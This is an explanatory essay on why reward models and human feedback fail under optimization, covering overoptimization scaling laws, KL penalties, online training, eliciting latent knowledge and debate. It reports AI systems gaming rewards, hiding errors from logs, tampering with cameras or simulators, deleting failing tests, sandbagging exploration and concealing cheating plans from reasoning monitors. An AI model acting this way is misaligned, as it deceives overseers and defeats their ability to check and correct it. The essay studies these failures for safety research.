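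They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method moved from the original policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original one. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

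In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

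Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data were equally robust to optimization. So low error helps, as the bound 2Cε suggests, but it doesn't remove the need to limit C.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses that fall outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will lengthen answers well past the point where extra length helps. The false assumption is that scores and quality keep the same relationship as the responses change. The experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out errors in human judgments, including those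 caused by what evaluators cannot see.

Direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on human preferences in a single step without a separate reward model, still have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones.

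*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the loss for best-of-n sampling that grows with the reward model's largest error rather than its average error. In the example above, the largest error is 1, a thousand times the average. When the reward model is poor enough to cause overoptimization, the bound is tighter for a softer version of the method, which favors high-scoring responses without always taking the top one.

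Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They derive this for a simplified model in which the true rewards follow a normal distribution. They then test the predicted effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

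With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gold score reached. With added noise that changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 percent, and plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model. The rule implies steeply diminishing returns, since 500 times as many comparisons raise the square root of log M by only about 40 percent. It also means that the KL limit should grow with log M, so a developer who copies the limit from a project with more data risks overoptimizing.

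### When limiting KL divergence is not enough

During training, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's original probability by e^(ηs), where s is the action's score and η measures how strongly training favors high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In the example with 1,000 actions, the scores run from 0.5 to 1, so no action can become more than e^(η/2) times as frequent as before. At η = 5 this factor is about 12, and the policy chooses the bad action 1.2 percent of the time, losing 0.006. With the same reward model, it chooses the bad action 13 percent of the time at η = 10 and 96 percent of the time at η = 20, where it loses 0.48.

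So a KL penalty can supply the condition on C. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this as the central step in its proofs. Under the penalty, every policy that could be the best stays within a bounded ratio of the original. But the ratio is bounded only if the reward model's scores are bounded, and many reward models have no maximum score built in.

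*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. It shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can raise its score through errors alone while its KL divergence from the original model stays small. Suppose the original model gives a certain response one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this response 1 percent of the time raises its average score by 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If a response that occurs one time in a trillion is overrated by a million points, giving it one time in 100,000 also adds 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats.

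Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If only the error is heavy-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the original model. Because KL divergence is an average, it barely rises when something becomes enormously more frequent but is still rare. A cap on C would register the increase, because the two responses have become 10,000 and 10 million times as frequent. The proof shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on how the training proceeds.

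If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no maximum. Light tails alone are not enough. In one of the paper's examples, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but almost none of the highest-scoring responses have quality above 1, because very high scores come far more often from mediocre responses with large positive errors than from exceptional responses.

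To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for tens of thousands of random and model-written texts looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

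These findings seem to conflict with the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response, so whatever earns a response an undeserved score also tends to make it worse. Nobody has confirmed this, and OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward model can do without correcting the model.

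### Labeling what optimization will find

Developers can also reduce the error itself by asking people to label more responses and using the labels to correct the reward model. But labels on typical responses help little if the errors that matter are rare. In the example with 1,000 actions, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing the bad one.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound of the same form as 2Cε. The loss is at most a constant times the reward model's squared error on the labeled responses times a coverage factor. This factor measures how much more often a response might appear in an optimized policy's output than in the labeling sample. Their method, envelope sampling, minimizes the worst-case coverage factor by sampling each response in proportion to the highest probability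 that any plausible optimized policy would assign it. The sample therefore contains many more of the rare responses that training might make common.

In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and another model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring model gave credit for vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, even when the writing model had invented them. Before training, only 1.6 percent of notes had three or more invented vital signs. The researchers labeled eight notes, used them to revise the scoring instructions, and trained the writing model against the revised scores.

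| Notes used for the revision | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sample | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The quality ratings came from a stronger language model, since having physicians read thousands of notes was impractical.

A second experiment used trivia questions to which the user had already stated a wrong answer. Optimizing against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the model's error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. The error rate was still above 33 percent with 256 labels on typical answers, but it was 2.1 percent with 256 labels from the envelope sample.

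Envelope sampling itself assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the current reward model, and it uses that distance to decide which optimized policies are plausible. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically cannot be verified. If the true reward is farther away than assumed, the sample may miss the responses that matter.

Designers may not be able to make a reward model good enough in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents that maximize a fixed reward based on outcomes, and argues that there are too many possible faults to list beforehand. In the paper's example, an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that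 trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could correct either fault, but only once they knew of it.

The paper's main theorem gives a minimum for the information a safe reward function must contain about what the designers want. The minimum is large if each outcome is unlikely to be attainable, because the reward function then has to rank many alternatives correctly. If the most attainable outcome can be reached one time in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is easily feasible. The paper's warning that the requirement would be prohibitive holds only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this. The theorem also assumes that what the designers think of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives the agent no information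 about the others, whereas real reward models rely on generalizing.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited capability can do better than no agent, even with a poor reward function. But limiting an agent's capability restricts what it can achieve, and they suggest learning human preferences while the agent is in use as a possible alternative.

### Online training

In online training, people keep labeling what the current policy does, and developers keep retraining the reward model and the policy on the new labels. Developers then no longer have to assume that a fixed dataset covers whatever the policy will later do.

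Suppose ten of the 1,000 actions are worth 0 but scored 1, and the policy makes 1,000 decisions between retrainings. In the first round, it picks one of the bad actions for all 1,000 decisions and loses 500 points. People label that action 0, the reward model learns the correction, and the policy switches to another bad action. After ten rounds, it has lost 5,000 points and no overrated actions are left. Without retraining, it would keep losing 0.5 points on every decision.

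Similar results hold in less artificial settings. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that under a KL penalty, the total loss grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that under conditions that include bounded rewards, the total loss can stay below a fixed limit however long training continues.

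Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining in rounds. Splitting the same distance d into k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Random noise in the scores lowers α, and the estimate implies that retraining does not correct this.

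Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The reward models became more reliable, especially when trained on the data from all rounds so far. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Starting each round from the original policy was more dependable but left less room for improvement.

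In terms of the proof, online training reduces the error on the chosen policy, because the new labels come from that policy, but it may not reduce the error on the best policy. If an action is worth 1 but the reward model scores it at 0.4, a policy that always picks the highest score will never try it, so nobody will label it. A KL penalty helps because it keeps some probability on every action the original policy could take.

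A capable model might also deliberately avoid actions that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot reinforce them. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this exploration hacking. The team wants evidence that a model is not passing up much reward in this way, but says nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. The labels also have to be right. If people approve of the bad action every time they see it, retraining will make the policy more likely to choose it.

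### Low stakes

Online training corrects a mistake only after the policy has made it. In the example with ten bad actions, the policy lost half a point for each mistake. If one of the ten had deleted a company's only backups, the correction would have come too late to prevent the loss.

The low-stakes assumption deals with this delay. UK AISI, following Christiano, defines a setting as low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The most damage any single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, has to be small compared with everything at stake. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, none of which can cost more than $5, and developers retrain it every night, a bad day costs at most $5,000. A large company could accept that, but it could not accept the same schedule for a system able to make a single transfer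 of $50 million.

When stakes are low, developers have to keep a model's error rate low and correct the model quickly when its inputs change, but they no longer have to show that it will behave well on every input it might meet. UK AISI relies on this in a safety case (a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use) for an AI agent that does research inside a company.

Developers can partly control whether this assumption holds, unlike the strategy-stealing assumption. They can limit what a system has permission to do, retrain it more often, or have people approve the few actions that would be hard to reverse. But retraining can't correct a mistake until there is feedback on it. If an economic policy takes five years to show its effects, the system will make five years of decisions before the feedback arrives, however often the developers update the model.

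Small decisions can also add up to a large one. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people might find it hard to take work back from AI systems after delegating most of it, because they might have no other way to do it nearly as efficiently and the systems might by then control the means people would need to choose differently. A company that hands over one more routine task each week can accurately call each step low-stakes, because it could reverse that step the following week. But limiting the harm from each decision doesn't ensure that the company could reverse ten years of them together.

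## Honesty when evaluators cannot see what the model knows

Online training corrects a reward model only if people label the new examples correctly. Sometimes they can't, because they can't see facts that would change their minds, though the model they are evaluating may have those facts. For example, a coding model that has traced a function and found a fault could report it to the reviewer or describe the function as safe.

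Honesty here means reporting what the model has concluded rather than what its evaluators will believe. It differs from accuracy, since a model that wrongly concludes a function is safe is honest when it says so. Where evaluators can check everything, they come to believe what is true, so a capable model gives the same answer whether it reports its own conclusions or predicts theirs. The two answers differ only where evaluators cannot check, and there they approve the answer that predicts their beliefs.

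### The camera story

In Christiano's camera story, a system predicts what a set of cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating. The system understands the world better than the people do, so some of its plans take control of the cameras in ways that nobody watching would recognize. It might change a few configuration files to open a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The cameras can then show anything, including a future that looks better than any the system could actually achieve.

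*Claim: if people sensibly rate what they see, the plan with the highest rating is a good one.*

The story is a global counterexample to this claim. The people rated sensibly, the second model predicted their ratings correctly, and the search found the plan with the highest rating. The claim's hidden lemma is that evaluators see everything that matters to them. The simulated agent whose movements only looked right in a flat video clip had already violated this lemma on a small scale.

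More labels do not help, because people would rate the staged video highly every time they saw it. A low-stakes setting does not help much, since developers can correct a mistake only after somebody notices it. Developers could also install more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider this sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system and because they would like to avoid a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI.

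### Training on partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what standard training does when an evaluator sees only part of what happened. Each run of the system has a return, which is the total reward for everything that happens in it. The evaluator sees some observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which run produced them. She then judges the run by the average return she expects under that belief. Shown two runs with expected returns g₁ and g₂, she prefers the first with probability

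1 / (1 + e^(−β(g₁ − g₂)))

where β measures how consistently she picks the run that looks better. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic model, since real people choose less rationally.

The standard algorithm treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of what happened. With enough comparisons, it learns how good each run looks to her, then trains a policy to produce runs that look as good to her as possible.

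In the paper's first example, an agent installs graphics software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4 points, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3, and not trying 0. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 1 point, and one that hides them averages 0.5. But a hidden failure leaves the same empty log as not trying. If the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an empty log hides a failure, she values the log at −1, and hiding errors appears to average 1.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. It would teach the agent to leave them visible only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

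Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a trained policy that looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and makes her overestimate its performance by more.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. The trained policy performs worse so that the evaluator underestimates it less. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 points and normally leaves nothing in the log, but loses 1 point if it produces a long, detailed log that wastes the reader's time. If an empty log makes the evaluator only 50 percent sure that the agent did anything, she values a silent success at 2 points. She values a success with a long log at 3, so the agent learns to write long logs even though a silent success is worth more.

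The paper proves that one of these failures must occur if the observations are deterministic (the same state always looks the same) and the best policy is not the one that looks best. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then E⁺ − E⁻ is how much better the policy looks than it is. The policy trained on her feedback looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

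Evaluators need not see everything for their feedback to be useful. Suppose the designers know exactly what an evaluator believes when she sees each log. Her choices reveal the average return she expects from each log, up to a constant, and the designers can try to work backward from these averages to the returns themselves. Write B for the matrix that turns returns into her averages, and Γ for the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each run. The designers can recover the returns, up to a constant, exactly when

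ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

In words, if a reward function produces returns that average to zero under every one of her beliefs, those returns must all be zero. If nonzero returns like this existed, the designers could add them to the true returns without changing any of her choices.

The first example fails this condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so only an average of the two cases' values can be inferred from the evaluator's choices. A reward function could assign 1,000 points to success with suppressed errors, offset by a low value for success without them, and still fit all her feedback. The second example meets the condition. When the condition holds, small mistakes about what the evaluator believes cause only small mistakes in the recovered returns.

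Lang and colleagues also simulated four versions of these examples. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the returns.

The requirement that evaluators see everything was therefore stricter than necessary, like Beta's requirement that every face be a triangle. Designers can instead assume that they know what evaluators believe and that those beliefs leave no ambiguity about the returns. This is still a lot to assume, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complicated system. The analysis also leaves out systems that tell evaluators directly what they have done.

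### Tests with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

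The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
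|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. When the trained reading model defended a wrong answer, it invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often.

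A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. It found that the reading model had received only the first few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models had not received the passages at all, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

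Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they saw no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward model. When they removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people.

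Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators have no time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper does not mention this choice. A grader that never sees the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator who cannot see what matters. The original experiment is therefore better evidence of what training does when the hidden lemma is badly violated than of how often ordinary training violates it.

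The clinical-notes experiment described above found a similar effect with an AI grader, which gave credit for invented vital signs.

### Asking the model what it knows

If evaluators cannot see what happened, they could ask the model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to train a model to answer such questions honestly. Its example is a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defenses, and its main part is a predictor, a model of what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a plan replaces the diamond with a fake, the predictor has to take this into account to predict the video, even though the video shows nothing unusual. The designers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

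People can answer that question confidently when the plan is simple, so the designers train the reporter on simple plans and hope it generalizes.

*Claim: a reporter that answers correctly whenever people can check will answer honestly when they cannot.*

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. On simple plans, people's conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. If the diamond has been replaced by a perfect fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training labels would favor the simulator, because it would copy them.

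As with an overrated action, training cannot rule out the bad reporter because the data lacks the cases that expose it. The last section's remedy of finding those cases and having people label them would not work here, because people would label them wrongly.

The report tests a series of proposals by Christiano's standard, under which one possible failure is enough to reject a proposal. In an early proposal, a person operates the vault herself, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that predicts this observer's answer gets the case wrong. But a reporter that predicts the answer of an imaginary observer who checks all hundred would match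 the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. The proposal assumes that people could, in principle, understand every attack the AI might find.

AI assistants could teach the operator more. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that assistants trained by amplification or debate work as intended, which sets aside the problem of knowledge that cannot be split into parts. The assistants would still have to explain what the predictor knows using a reasonable amount of computation. Training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training one only to predict the fold. The strategy therefore assumes that explaining something takes little more computation than learning it.

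Other proposals aim to make training favor the translator even though both reporters fit the labels. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to match each human concept to something in the predictor. A penalty for complexity might therefore favor the translator. In the counterexample, the predictor describes the world atom by atom. To report how many people are in a room, the translator has to work up from atoms to molecules, then to solid objects, then to people. The simulator is no more complex than before, because people still reason the same way. So the penalty works only if translation stays simpler than a model of human reasoning, however detailed the predictor becomes.

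"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a penalty for computation time as more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty would need training questions hard enough to make the simulator slower than the translator, and the report leaves open whether anyone could find them.

Another proposal relies on the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor has to work out whether a thief takes the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show. The simulator, a reporter that predicts what people will believe, needs the video, so a penalty for using late results should count against it. This can fail if a thief first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not take it. The simulator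 can then answer earlier than a reporter that waits for the facts. The proposal therefore assumes that the predictor never takes longer to work out what is true than what people will believe.

The Alignment Research Center, where the three authors worked, then offered prizes for other ideas. *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 entries by the counterexamples that apply to them. One group starts with a thief who hides the theft behind a screen showing a film of the diamond. He puts the screen up faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so the translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalize sudden switches if it could tell when two situations are almost identical, which the entries judged by comparing the predictor's internal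 states. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" completely changes what its state means while barely changing the state itself.

Some of the counterexamples also needed assumptions. Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help another AI system with a task. A bad reporter could pass information to that system through its choice of words, so entrants restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter might still use its answers about things people can't check to hide information. It acknowledged that this counterexample needed an extra pessimistic assumption about the world, and it awarded those entries prizes.

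The report shows that accuracy on questions people can check gives no reason to expect a translator, though it does not show that training would produce a human simulator. The problem was still open in 2025. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a new version of debate, Beth Barnes wrote that even a protocol that recognized a wider range of honest arguments would not fully solve it, because a model might know things for which it has no argument a person could understand.

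### Errors that people share

Evaluators can also judge wrongly when they see everything relevant. If their errors are independent, developers can reduce them by asking more people. For example, if five reviewers each have an independent 10 percent chance of approving a faulty code change, a majority will approve it less than 1 percent of the time. But if all five overlook the same kind of fault, adding reviewers does not help, and training will favor changes with that fault.

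In another comment on the post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen in a debate if people always found negatively worded claims improbable and positively worded ones probable. In this version of debate, one system splits a claim into subclaims and another estimates the probability of each. The first system can gain by showing that the estimates are inconsistent or that they differ from the judge's final verdict.

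Suppose the judge gives an 80 percent chance that at least nine in ten users will see no errors, and a 5 percent chance that more than one in ten will see errors. Exactly one of these claims must be true, so the figures should add up to 100 percent. The second system can either copy the judge's figures and be inconsistent, or give consistent figures and disagree with the judge about at least one of them. Steiner expected the first system to win either way, because it chooses the subclaims.

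Irving replied that amplification and debate are faster ways to carry out a very large evaluation that would follow every branch of every argument. Their safety then depends on every slight variation on the full evaluation being safe, and on training producing one of those variations. A shared bias can break the first condition regardless of whether the second holds. Steiner's example is a local counterexample to a step in the original case for debate, that the judge would judge the final point correctly.

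In a separate 2025 post, Irving suggested that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error. For instance, a protocol could show the judge every claim in both a positive and a negative wording, which would expose the bias in Steiner's example but not a bias that stayed the same in every wording. Irving was particularly concerned about optimism, because many organizations plan to use these schemes to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and people like to think a new safety scheme might work.

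### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can see part of what a model has worked out. If a coding model writes that it can't fix a bug and will delete the failing test instead, a person or a monitoring model can catch the problem even when the finished change looks fine.

*Claim: if a model's written reasoning contains no sign of cheating, the model is probably not cheating.*

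Researchers found a counterexample when they penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat. The model learned to leave out the plans but kept cheating. The hidden lemma was that training does not reward reasoning for how it looks. Once a grader scores the reasoning, a model can earn more reward by writing reasoning that the grader scores highly, just as the system in the camera story earns more by showing people what they want to see.

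Stated as a condition, the lemma requires developers to keep the written reasoning hidden from the graders that assign rewards in training. A monitor can still read it, as long as the monitor's verdicts do not affect the rewards.

Developers can check this condition by inspecting their own training setup, so it is much easier to verify than an assumption about what an evaluator believes or how a predictor represents a diamond. They can still break it indirectly by training several versions of a model and keeping the one whose reasoning looks cleanest, which selects for appearance even though no grader saw the reasoning. Meeting the condition also doesn't ensure that a model writes down everything it works out. If a model can plan to delete a test without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will find nothing wrong.

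## The assumption that hard questions break into easy parts

Christiano and colleagues argue for amplification on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than a single copy. At least four conditions, reconstructed here, must hold for this to stay true in every round.

1. The question has a decomposition into easier subquestions.
2. The overseer, the person who does the splitting, can find it.
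3. An assistant can answer each subquestion in isolation.
4. Errors do not accumulate as the answers are combined.

### A task that fails each assumption

A senior engineer looks at some code and feels sure it will be hard to maintain. When asked why, she can say only that she has built up many such hunches over the years and that they usually turn out right. An assistant could count the functions or list the dependencies, but those answers would not be enough to reach her conclusion. As far as anyone can tell, her judgment can't be broken into easier questions.

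A question can break into easy parts without the overseer finding them, as an old puzzle shows. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. An overseer can settle it with two easy subquestions, which are how many squares of each color remain and how many of each color a domino covers. There are 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, and each domino covers one of each, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. An overseer who never thinks of the colors will have her assistants try one arrangement after another.

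The obvious way to split up a crossword is by clue. An assistant who sees only the clue "European river" and five blank squares could reasonably write Rhine, Rhône, Loire, Seine or Tagus. Only the crossing words show which is right. Amplification can partly solve this because the copies of the assistant can work one after another, so the overseer can give each one the letters already in the grid. But a wrong river will then mislead the copies that work on the crossing words.

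To see how errors accumulate, suppose an engineer wants to know exactly how often a program calls an outdated function. The program has ten folders, each with ten subfolders of ten files. She asks one assistant about each folder, each of them asks another assistant about each subfolder, and those ask one about each file. Counting the engineer, who adds up the folder totals, this tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. If each node is right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 33 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, it is about 1 in 70,000. Even at 99.9 percent, adding a fourth level below the top would reduce the chance to about 1 in 67,000. For a 90 percent chance that the whole tree is right, each node could make only about one mistake in 10,500 answers.

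Many questions are less sensitive to a single error. If the engineer only wants to know whether the function is still in common use, one miscounted file hardly matters. In a 2018 discussion, Christiano gave a weaker version of the requirement, that the team should do well as long as the model's average answer is good. He had in mind tasks that people can repeat, such as searching for an input that makes another model misbehave. If each search independently misses such an input one time in ten, three searches will all miss it one time in a thousand.

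Repetition also helps inside the tree. If three assistants at every node decided by majority vote, and each was 99.9 percent accurate, the exact count would be right about 99.7 percent of the time. But this also depends on the assistants making errors independently, and copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

### Inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano described a counterexample to his own scheme, based on information he called inaccessible. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model that has learned to report checkable things will also report it correctly. What Alice will say next is accessible, because anyone can wait and listen. A model that predicts her words well probably also represents some of what she is thinking. But learning to predict her words doesn't teach the model to describe her thoughts, and nobody can check its description.

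To illustrate the problem, Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately far into the future, but they still have no theory of gravity.

The network's knowledge came from training, which made many small adjustments and kept those that improved the predictions. In Christiano's story, this search is much more complicated than anything the finished model can do while answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous and complex for the model to store. The overseer therefore cannot split the search into parts to delegate. An exponentially large team of people might repeat the search in principle, but amplification trains a single model to give the team's answers,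 and that model would have to supply the intermediate results.

Christiano argues that developers who refuse to use a model whose knowledge they cannot access would lose out to those who use it. He compares the developers who refuse to a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two versions and keeping the one that does better on some easily measured result. Such a company would let its code become unmaintainable and lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither. Developers who do rely on the model face the same problem as in the camera story, where the system may know that someone has tampered with the cameras but people have no way to find out.

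He also saw that to steer AI toward what they want, people need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, whereas a dangerous system could pursue any long-term goal that happens to be accessible.

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because they would eventually run into knowledge that neither could bring out. In Lakatos's terms, this is a global counterexample to the claim that repeated amplification can answer any question a capable model could, and the guilty lemma is the assumption that such questions can be decomposed. Christiano still thought the scheme was by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, and he told a commenter that he was trying to pin down its hard cases and had not become more pessimistic.

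### Translation without a bilingual speaker

*"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (Christiano, 2020) gives a simpler case. Developers train a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon, with no translated texts or bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both languages, so in some sense it should be able to explain a Klingon sentence in English. But a person who knows no Klingon can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, so ordinary human feedback doesn't help.

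Splitting up the question doesn't help much either. Suppose one assistant says that "qapla" means "great success" and another says that it means "minor success". They can cite sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, and the overseer would have to average over a great many. To understand any of them, she also needs to know what the other words mean, which may be just as uncertain. The assistants may not be able to cite the evidence at all, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can translate a word without remembering all the texts that taught them what it means.

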